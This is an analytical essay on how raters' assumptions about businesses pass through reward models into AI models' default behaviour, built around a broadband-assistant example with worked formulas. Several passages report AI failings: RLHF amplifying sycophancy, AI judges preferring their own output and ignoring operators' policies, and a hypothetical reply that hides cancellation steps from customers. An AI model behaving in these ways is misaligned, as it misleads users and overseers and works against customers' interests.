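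However, some of the improvement may have come from working through a checklist rather than from the context itself. Raters who had the context had to check each response against every follow-up answer before giving an overall preference. A developer could copy this by turning the broadband brief into questions, such as "Does the response quote a rival's price?", but checking them would take time. The questions in the study had more than nine follow-ups each on average, too many for a rater with five minutes to check properly.

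Context has a much larger effect when researchers write it to settle the matter. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people think a chatbot should answer a harmful-looking request. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's project page, each of 450 requests was paired with one context that makes it safe and another that makes it unsafe, and about 21 people judged each combination. Context changed people's judgments substantially, an effect that would appear by chance less than once in 10,000 times. AI models, particularly commercial ones, often disagreed with people about requests in safe contexts.

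The line about old prices in the broadband brief resembles these contexts because it bears directly on the choice. Most of what a company would write about itself is more like the line about friendly answers. Raters can evidently use a decisive fact when they have one, so the main difficulty is including that fact in the brief.

### More background can make things worse

A developer unsure which facts matter might send raters everything, such as the company's whole customer-service manual. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) found in *Context Does Matter* that this can backfire. They asked online workers to judge the relevance and usefulness of replies from 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Three workers judged each reply, with different amounts of background. The table shows how far they agreed, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

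| Background the workers saw | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None of the earlier conversation | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the earlier conversation | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of the earlier conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's account of what the person wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| The person's own first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The full conversation helped workers agree on relevance, where they only had to check whether a film fitted the request, but it reduced agreement on usefulness. When judging usefulness, workers also saw the film-seeker's next message, which sometimes clashed with what had come before. For example, the reply might suggest a film the person had already mentioned, and the person might then say they planned to watch it. Some workers would count that as a success and others as a wasted suggestion.

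GPT-4's summaries produced better agreement on usefulness than the full conversation, but no better than showing nothing. The person's own request, which was very short, worked best on both measures. For a broadband company, this suggests quoting the head of customer service instead of asking a model to condense the manual. The workers also complained that the summaries lost the person's emotion. A paraphrase of the broadband brief might turn "We don't want that again" into "The company prefers accurate pricing", and a rater could then reasonably pick a price comparison that looked accurate.

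Workers with no background also rated more replies as relevant. Siro and colleagues think that people who lack the information to find fault tend to give a reply the benefit of the doubt. If raters do the same with a company they know nothing about, they will approve of price comparisons because they know of no reason to object.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Neither Malaviya's study nor Siro's could check raters' verdicts with the person who had asked. In Malaviya's, language models wrote the context, so it belonged to no real person. Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the people in the conversations, and they warn that the answer that workers agreed on may not have been the most accurate. Both studies mainly measured whether raters agreed. Like a developer's guidelines, a brief can increase agreement without increasing accuracy.

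Suppose that, without a brief, each rater independently picks the response the company wants 60% of the time. Two raters then agree on 52% of items (0.6² + 0.4²). Now give them a brief, and suppose each picks the response it points to 90% of the time. They agree on 82% of items (0.9² + 0.1²), whether the brief is right or wrong. If it points to the right response on a share q of items, the raters are right on

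0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

of them. This beats the original 60% only if q is above 62.5%. A brief that pointed the wrong way on half of the items would reduce accuracy to 50% while increasing agreement by 30 percentage points. A contracting firm that checks quality by measuring agreement would record a great improvement.

A brief can easily be wrong. The company might close the team that offers discounts and forget to tell the developer. Raters would then keep picking B for a call that can no longer save anyone money. The head of customer service might dislike price comparisons while marketing plans an advertising campaign around them. Or an account manager at the developer might write the brief from memory after one meeting.

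### AI judges that stick to their training

Developers also use AI models as judges, and a model could easily read a different brief for every item. In Malaviya's experiment, AI judges made more use of the context than people did. Context raised agreement among the AI judges by about 3 to 11 percentage points, a significant increase for every pair of models. When only the judges had the context, the AI judges reversed their verdict on GPT-4o and Gemini, but the human judges did not.

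AI judges were much less flexible when the instructions conflicted with their training. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to decide whether requests were safe, then changed the definition of "safe". One new policy allowed any mention of self-harm but banned all sexual content. Another banned even neutral questions on sensitive subjects, such as where to find help for self-harm. On a set of 779 requests in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average when they should have changed more than 15%. They also did about as well with no policy as with the researchers' standard one, which suggests that they had been relying on their training.

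Most of the judges could follow unusual instructions, correctly applying an absurd policy that banned only ball sports, although some Claude models still marked dangerous requests that had nothing to do with sport as unsafe. When the policy changed, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts if the researchers asked for category "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe". Alloula and colleagues conclude that a business trying to apply its own policy may end up applying a leading AI developer's policy.

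The models in this study included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their developers have since replaced. A company's view of price comparisons is also less likely than a view on self-harm to conflict with safety training. But a judge whose training favours full answers might still pick response A despite the line about complaints. The category result suggests that asking the judge whether a response quotes a rival's price, instead of which response is better, would partly solve this.

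A developer could test AI judges and human raters for this fault without involving the company. One group would get the broadband brief, and another would get the same brief with the fourth line reversed to say that the company welcomes price comparisons. If both groups pick B equally often, they are not using the line. The test can show whether writing the brief was worthwhile, but not whether the brief is right.

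### Epoch AI grades its own work

Alternatively, the business can do the judging itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has done this with tasks from its own work. In a round of tests from October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, about as much context as a new employee would get, one attempt and no human help.

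In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch graded AI models' work against the standards it sets for its staff. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of its rubric items, but Epoch would have rejected the work or asked for revisions on every task. For one task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. An outside rater who didn't know the house style might well have preferred the chart with more information.

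Epoch tested newer models the following month. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of performance across many benchmarks. An organisation like Epoch could have chosen either model based on the index, but Epoch's own grades were a clear reason to choose Fable.

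Another business might get the opposite result. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, built a set of 206 tasks with 14 specialised partners, covering fields such as chip design, law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on these tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, although they thought it poor at software engineering. The two results don't conflict, because the work was different, but they suggest that a business can't safely assume the model that suits others will suit it.

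Epoch's results are limited evidence about outside raters. Most benchmarks have fixed answers and measure different skills from Epoch's tasks, so the 17-point gap doesn't show that outsiders misjudged anything. Epoch also used only 11 equally weighted tasks, so a model that went from complete failure to complete success on one would gain nine points. And Epoch was grading finished work, while a broadband company would be judging what its assistant should do in a situation nobody had planned for.

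Epoch both made the request and graded the results, so nobody had to guess whether it likes simple charts. A broadband company could copy this arrangement on a smaller scale by collecting 100 awkward questions from real customers, with two possible responses to each, and having a manager pick the better one. At five minutes per question, that is about a day's work. Software teams often keep such test sets and rerun them whenever they change the prompt or the model.

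### Criteria that change during grading

A business that judges for itself may not know what it wants at the start. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners use a tool for checking the output of language models. The tool helped them write criteria and grade examples, then looked for automatic checks that matched their grades. As they graded, the practitioners added criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and reinterpreted old ones to suit what the model tended to produce. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and describe the problem as circular because people need criteria to grade output but work out those criteria by grading.

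The same thing would probably happen to the head of customer service. After reading 20 responses, they might realise that they object only to price comparisons that leave out the exit fee. Even a carefully written brief might not have revealed this, because the question had never come up. Nine people is a small group, and they were building software rather than running a help desk. But topic owners in Sakai and colleagues' study also changed their minds when they rechecked their judgments.

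Criteria drift weakens the case for writing a brief once and sending it off. It also means that a company's first few verdicts may not match its later ones. A sensible company would write a brief, grade a few dozen responses, correct the brief, and then regrade the early responses. But a manager who sees only one model's responses may come to accept that model's habits as the standard. Including a few answers from the company's best human agents would give the manager something else to compare with.

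The corrected brief would be much more useful to outside raters than the first version, especially with the graded examples attached. So the two options work best together. The company judges enough cases to find out what it thinks, and raters then use the corrected brief and examples to judge many more.

Automatic graders can extend the company's judgments in a similar way, but only if somebody keeps checking their grades against people's. In Epoch's November tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A company that used the same model to answer customers and to grade the answers might therefore get grades that are too high.

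### Learning from customers and former employees

Operators can also learn from what happens after they deploy a model. The broadband company could give response A to half of the customers who ask about rivals and response B to the other half, then count how many in each group leave, complain or call back. This works even if a manager doesn't know what they want, because the company can look at results instead of opinions.

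Only large companies have enough customers to test which response to a rare question keeps more of them. Suppose that 20% of customers stay after response A and 22% after response B. By a common rule of thumb, a test needs about 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d² customers in each group, where p is the average rate and d is the difference between the groups. That comes to about 6,600 per group. If one conversation in 100 concerns rivals, the company would need around 1.3 million conversations to fill both groups. A small provider would do better to ask its manager which response is better.

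Users' own ratings are quicker to collect, but *UXBench* showed that few users leave one. The ratings also measure the customer's satisfaction rather than the company's.

A developer that can't reach operators could recruit people who used to work for them. It could ask a former call-centre manager, for example, to write a system prompt and a brief for the company they know best, leaving out its name, and then to judge responses under that prompt. Unlike Meta's annotators, who made up their businesses, the manager would remember a real one, including why it had its rules and what went wrong when staff broke them.

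Consulting a former manager seems a cheap way to get closer to an operator's judgment, though I found no published test of it. The manager's memories may be out of date and would reflect one department's view of the company. The manager may also owe the former employer confidentiality, which could still cover details such as its discount policy after the company's name is removed. The method is fairly safe for customs that everyone in the trade knows, but less safe for the private facts that would make it most useful.

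### Cost, secrecy and who takes part

Doing what Epoch did takes skilled staff. Epoch AI's job advert, *Researcher, Evaluations*, offers $115,000 to $200,000 a year for someone to build realistic office tasks, write the rubrics and test models on them. At the $15 an hour that US data workers typically earned in the 2025 survey, the lower salary would pay for 92,000 five-minute comparisons, before the contracting firm's margin. Few operators would spend that much on an assistant that answers questions about bills. A day of a manager's time is more realistic, but it would produce only about 100 judgments, far fewer than a developer trains on.

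Secrecy is less of a problem when the company does the judging. A brief reveals the company's reasons to everyone who rates the item, possibly thousands of contractors. A company that grades in-house can send the developer its picks without the reasons, or send nothing and use the results only to improve its own prompt. But if it sends nothing, the developer learns nothing from the grading about what operators want, so the model's defaults don't improve for anybody else.

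If developers collect briefs or verdicts, they will probably hear mostly from large customers, which have account managers and staff to spare. Imagine 100 broadband companies, of which ten are large. All ten large companies have a team that can offer discounts to people who want to leave, but only 18 of the 90 small ones do, so the true share is 28%. If all the large companies reply to the developer, along with ten typical small ones, two of which have such a team, the developer will find that 12 of the 20 companies have one, or 60%. It may then conclude that offering people who want to leave a call is usually a good idea.

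Small operators depend much more on a model's default behavior than large companies do, because large companies can afford to write and test long system prompts. A small operator that writes three untested lines is also the least likely to have told anyone what it wants. This weakens the argument that large companies should count for more because they serve more customers. A developer that wants good defaults would do better to pay a random sample of small operators for an hour of their time than to wait for volunteers.

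### When the company's choice is bad for the customer

The operator is the best judge of what it wants, but not of what is fair to its users. If the broadband company could choose any response, it might prefer a third, C, which offers the call and leaves out the cancellation steps. It might have data showing that C keeps more customers because some give up trying to cancel. C would probably break the rule in Anthropic's constitution that operators may not use Claude against users. A developer that trained its model on operators' verdicts without checking them would teach it to obstruct customers whenever that is profitable.

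A brief doesn't remove this conflict and can hide it, because raters who have just read about the company's discounts and complaints may forget about the person asking. The brief also covers customers in general, while the harm depends on the individual. *Safe for Whom?*, by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, makes this argument about the financial and health advice that millions of people now seek from chatbots. Even at the broadband company, a customer whose contract ended last month would owe no exit fee, and a price comparison could be the most useful answer for that person.

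Developers could put separate questions to two groups. Outside raters would first decide whether each response is honest and fair to the user, and would reject C because it hides the cancellation steps. The company, or raters using a brief the company has checked, would then choose between A and B. The outside raters would still have to decide how hard an assistant may push a customer who wants to cancel to take a call, but most of them have been in that customer's position.

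## How do raters' assumptions become a model's default behaviour?

A rater's choice of reply affects customers only through training. It helps train the reward model, which is then used to train the AI model. The formulas for both steps are simple enough to show what happens to a rater's mistaken belief at each step.

### From picks to a default

In the earlier example, a mistaken belief about broadband companies led 90% of raters to pick response A, which compared prices, over response B, which offered a call. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual formula for reward models, that split means A scores about 2.2 points higher than B (r(A) − r(B) = ln 9).

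The developer then trains the AI model to earn high scores, but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a model that chases scores alone can drift towards odd responses that the reward model overrates. Let s be the share of the time that the starting model gives A rather than B, t the same share after training, and β the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the t that maximises

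t × r(A) + (1 − t) × r(B) − β × [t ln(t ÷ s) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t) ÷ (1 − s))]

The first two terms are the average score. The part in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives

t ÷ (1 − t) = s ÷ (1 − s) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) ÷ β)

So training multiplies the odds of A by exp(2.2 ÷ β). *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising models' responses, includes a proof of the same rule for any number of responses. The table shows the result for three starting models.

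| Starting model gives A | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 90% | 99% |
| 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
| 1% of the time | 8% | 45% |

If A and B start out equally likely and β is 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split exactly. Halving β squares the multiplier, from 9 to 81, so customers almost never see B, even though one rater in ten picked it.

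A slim majority of raters can determine which response a model gives every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of 51% of raters preferring one response. With no penalty, the trained model would give only that response. By the formula above, a very weak penalty (β = 0.01) would still produce it 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues also show that the starting model's own leaning carries through training, even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

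The last row of the table shows that training changes a model little if the model already behaves one way nearly all the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a study of models that agree with users' false beliefs. They also find that training makes a behaviour more common when responses that show it tend to score higher. In their experiments, responses that agreed with the user often scored higher, and this difference shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried.

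Training only approximates the ideal end point these formulas describe, and a real model can write far more than two replies. But the formulas explain why a rater's belief about one company spreads to others. The reward model scores the text of the system prompt, the customer's message and the response. If 100 broadband companies write "bills and payments" and a customer of each asks about a rival, it scores a given response the same for all 100, including the 70 that don't want the comparison.

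### When only the raters have the brief

A developer might try to fix this by giving raters an accurate brief on each company. Suppose the briefs work perfectly, and raters always pick A for the 30% of companies that are open and B for the 70% that are guarded. A then wins 30% of comparisons, and B's reward is higher than A's by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. If the model was equally likely to give A or B before training, afterwards it gives B 70% of the time at β = 1 and about 84% at β = 0.5.

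| Raters | β | Model gives A | Response suits the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without briefs | 1 | 90% | 34% |
| Without briefs | 0.5 | 99% | 30% |
| With accurate briefs | 1 | 30% | 58% |
| With accurate briefs | 0.5 | 16% | 64% |

The briefs roughly double the share of companies that get the response they want. Even though the raters were all right about every company, the model still gives the wrong response more than a third of the time. It never receives the briefs, so it has to treat open and guarded companies alike, and no value of β can raise its success rate above 70%.

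Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that standard training combines the choices by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks responses by how often each beats the others. With two responses, that is the share of comparisons each one wins.

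Counting how often raters prefer each response leaves out how much each company would mind getting the wrong one. In the earlier example, A was the better choice only if more than 57% of companies were open. If 55% were open, well-briefed raters would pick A 55% of the time and the reward model would score it higher, although B would be worth slightly more on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to numerical values by least squares would learn the average value instead. A developer could therefore also ask briefed raters how much the company would mind getting the response it didn't prefer, though they might find that harder to judge.

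The developer could also put the brief into the system prompt during training. The model could then learn to avoid price comparisons for a company that has had complaints about them. This helps operators who include such facts in their prompts, but those who write short prompts without them still get the default behaviour. Showing the brief to a reward model that has never trained on briefs is not enough either. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested whether describing a social group in the prompt would make reward models score answers as that group would, and found almost no statistically significant effects.

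### Split ratings and firm scores

If half of the raters picked A and half picked B, the Bradley-Terry formula would give the two responses equal scores, and training would not change the starting model's behaviour. Reward models don't reliably work like this. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which three to five people had judged each pair of responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, excluding pairs on which everyone was nearly indifferent.

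Most of the disagreements had causes other than mistakes. When the researchers sorted samples of them by cause, about a fifth in each dataset involved a request that people could reasonably read in more than one way. Many others reflected different tastes in length or format. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models and compared the scores each model gave to the two responses in a pair. One model learned from the raters' combined helpfulness scores, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters had agreed, and by 1.34 points, almost as much, when some had strongly preferred one response and others the other. Training on every rater's label instead of a combined one did not solve this problem.

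A reward model probably does this because it scores a new pair by its resemblance to thousands of others. If raters usually reward full answers, it will score the fuller response higher even on questions they disagree about. The broadband companies could therefore get a firm default on rivals' prices even though raters disagreed about them.

Zhang et al. and Siththaranjan et al. propose reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. A wide range would be a sign that people disagree, or that they know something that isn't in the reward model's input. For the broadband question, the developer could then train the model to give a reply that few companies would mind, such as the cancellation steps alone.

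### What preference data teaches

Public preference datasets give some idea of which leanings raters pass on to models. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven of these datasets with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks data down into a few recognisable features. They used it to identify how paired responses differed, then checked which differences predicted people's choices, holding response length constant.

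People mostly liked direct answers and clear formatting. On LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and a refusal lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, giving advice without first asking a clarifying question raised the chance by 7 points, and expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14. These preferences favour response A, which answers the customer's question about the rival, over response B, which offers a call instead. But the data comes mostly from general conversations, so it doesn't show what raters would choose on behalf of a business.

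The reasons for raters' preferences are sometimes easy to misread. In one dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could still learn to penalise mentions of it everywhere. Similarly, raters who reject price comparisons in billing conversations as off-topic could teach a model to avoid them even in a shopping assistant, where customers need them.

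Raters also can't teach a model about a feature on which the two responses never differ. If both responses in every pair compared prices, raters' beliefs about price comparisons would have no effect on the model. The developer decides what raters can express when it chooses how to generate the responses.

These features only correlate with people's choices, but Movva and colleagues also tested the effect of changing some labels. LMArena's voters often preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these choices and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46%, where guessing would score 25%, and its performance on other subjects did not get worse. So a consistent preference in the labels can greatly change a reward model.

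*PRISM-X* (2026) found evidence that such leanings also affect a model's replies. First replies from models trained on people's preferences were on average 71 characters longer than those from models without this training, and the gap grew over the conversation. Training also strengthened traits that people had rewarded. Of the four traits measured, specificity best predicted people's ratings, even after allowing for length, and a price comparison is more specific than an offer of a call.

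### Whom unprompted answers suit

Malaviya and colleagues, who ran the experiment on adding context to vague questions, separately examined which users a model's answers suit when it has no information about the person asking. They chose questions whose best answer depends on the user's age, income, culture or expertise, up to 1,000 for each attribute. GPT-4o answered them without any context. Another model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, then rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of users.

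By Gemini's ratings, GPT-4o's answers suited people with a basic grasp of the subject better than experts. They also suited Western users, people with middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults better than others. To check these ratings, Malaviya and colleagues asked people to rate answers to 75 of the questions. The correlation between people's ratings and Gemini's, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order, was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income. The finding about income is therefore shaky, and the researchers want stronger agreement before drawing firm conclusions.

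The analysis supports the idea that a default suits some people better than others, even when nobody chose it for that reason. It doesn't show where the default came from, since a model trained mostly on Western websites might give similar answers without any raters. It also covers users rather than operators. A similar study of operators could give a model bare system prompts from real businesses and ask each business to rate the results.

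Defaults can also change without the operator doing anything. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models on requirements that a developer might leave out of a prompt. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model became 48% less likely to make its answers easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support. Across all the updates they studied, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones.

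Models reliably met unstated requirements about format in 71% of cases, a much higher rate than for other kinds of requirement. Yang and colleagues suggest that formatting requirements are common enough that developers' training has taught models to meet them. This is consistent with the strong preference for formatting that Movva and colleagues found among raters, though neither study traced the models' behaviour to raters' preferences.

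### Defaults without raters

An assistant that compares prices by default may have learned to do so from raters, but the behaviour could have at least four other sources. The assistant may have learned it from its initial training text, which includes many articles comparing broadband deals. The developer's staff may have written example conversations that answer every part of a customer's question. An AI judge may have scored the assistant's replies against written principles such as helpfulness. Or the assistant may have learned to give complete answers from tasks that a program scores automatically, such as mathematics problems.

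Reward models inherit some of their values from the base models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models trained on different base models favoured different values, even when the researchers controlled for the source and quantity of preference data. It also traced similar differences between existing reward models to their base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The same choices by the same raters could therefore produce different defaults at two companies using different base models.

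Automatic scoring can produce uniform behaviour with no rater involved. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks on which a response either passes or fails. Many different responses may pass, but a model can get full marks by repeating one of them, and the paper predicts that a weak penalty pushes training in that direction. Someone who noticed that an assistant always replied in the same way might wrongly conclude that raters had agreed.

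The finished model's behaviour can't show whether its default came from raters. Under the training formula at β = 1, a model that starts at even odds between A and B and learns from raters who favour A nine to one ends up giving A 90% of the time. A model that starts at 90% and learns from evenly split ratings, with equal scores for A and B, stays at 90%. Customers would see the same behaviour from both models, even though raters had no effect on the second. The preference data wouldn't be enough to explain a default without the starting model for comparison.

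### Training two models to find out

Changing only the raters would separate these causes. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, come closest to doing so. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts, all drawn from the same set. They then trained separate models on ratings from different social groups, using the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison, and repeated this with seven starting models.

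The choice of raters made a small but measurable difference. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity on the study's scale than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on white and Black participants' ratings was similar.

How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more. Compared with no training, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, taking a majority vote by 0.158, and using only unanimous ratings by 0.039. The last reduction may be so small partly because raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses, which left little to train on. Ali and colleagues used fairly small models and scored the results with GPT-4o-mini, which matched human experts' judgments 85% of the time. They also varied who the raters were, whereas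 the question about operators is what raters know.

A similar experiment could answer that question. A developer would recruit 100 businesses with short system prompts and pay someone at each to write a brief. It would then collect customers' questions that the prompts don't cover, generate two responses to each, and randomly split raters into two groups. Both groups would judge the same pairs, but only one would have the briefs. The developer would train two copies of the same starting model, one on each group's picks, with the same β and number of comparisons. Neither copy would receive a brief.

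Another 100 businesses, which had played no part in the training, would then each read both models' responses to questions that their own prompts didn't cover and pick the response they preferred. They wouldn't know which model wrote which. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 55–45 preference, the developer would need about 780 verdicts, or eight from each business. It would need more if verdicts from the same business tended to favour the same model.

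Some additions would make the result easier to interpret. A third group of raters could read irrelevant background of the same length, such as the company's history, to test whether any improvement came from reading more carefully. The developer should also test the starting model, since raters can't have created a habit it already had. And it should train several copies for each group, because two training runs on the same data can differ by chance.

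If the models trained on ratings from briefed and unbriefed raters behaved alike, raters' ignorance of the business would not be an important cause of the default. If the models behaved differently and the businesses preferred the one trained on briefed raters' ratings, mistaken assumptions had been reaching customers. If the models differed but the businesses preferred neither, raters' beliefs would shape defaults, but the briefs would not have made those beliefs more accurate on average. Both groups of raters would still share many tastes, such as a liking for lists, so the experiment would measure only the effect of missing knowledge, not raters' whole influence.

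### Who bears the cost

With the values used earlier, a guarded company loses 0.8 whenever the assistant gives A, and an open company loses 0.6 whenever it gives B. Under the default from unbriefed raters at β = 1, a guarded company loses 0.72 on average each time a customer asks about a rival, and an open one loses 0.06. Briefing the raters lowers the guarded company's loss to 0.24 but raises the loss for open companies, which are the minority, to 0.42. The average loss across all companies falls from 0.52 to 0.29.

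Those in the minority may also have more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps high-school students with university admissions. Most users come from well-off families and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but students who can't afford university without the grant may never hear of it.

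An operator can usually avoid an unwanted default by writing an instruction. The formula applies the same default only to prompts that look alike, and adding "Do not quote competitors' prices" makes a prompt look different from the others. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt.

An operator has to notice the default before changing it. If one conversation in 100 is about a rival, a manager who reads 50 transcripts has only about a 40% chance of seeing any.

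The instruction also has to be accurate. "Do not discuss competitors" would stop the price comparisons, but it might also stop the assistant from helping a new customer switch from a rival. The operator probably isn't entitled to change some defaults, such as telling customers how to cancel.

If a prompt includes an instruction for every possible gap, the model may not follow them all. With 19 requirements in one prompt, GPT-4o followed each one 85% of the time on average, and a smaller Llama model 80%. These models date from 2024, and current ones can probably handle longer lists. For the Llama model, Yang and colleagues got better results by using software to select which requirements to state, leaving out many that the model already met. This shortened prompts by more than 40% and improved performance by 3.8%.

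A short prompt like this relies on defaults that the next update may change. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend that operators keep a full list of what they want, including what they leave out of the prompt, and check every item whenever the model changes. The broadband company, for example, would test how the new model answers questions about a rival's prices before customers use it.
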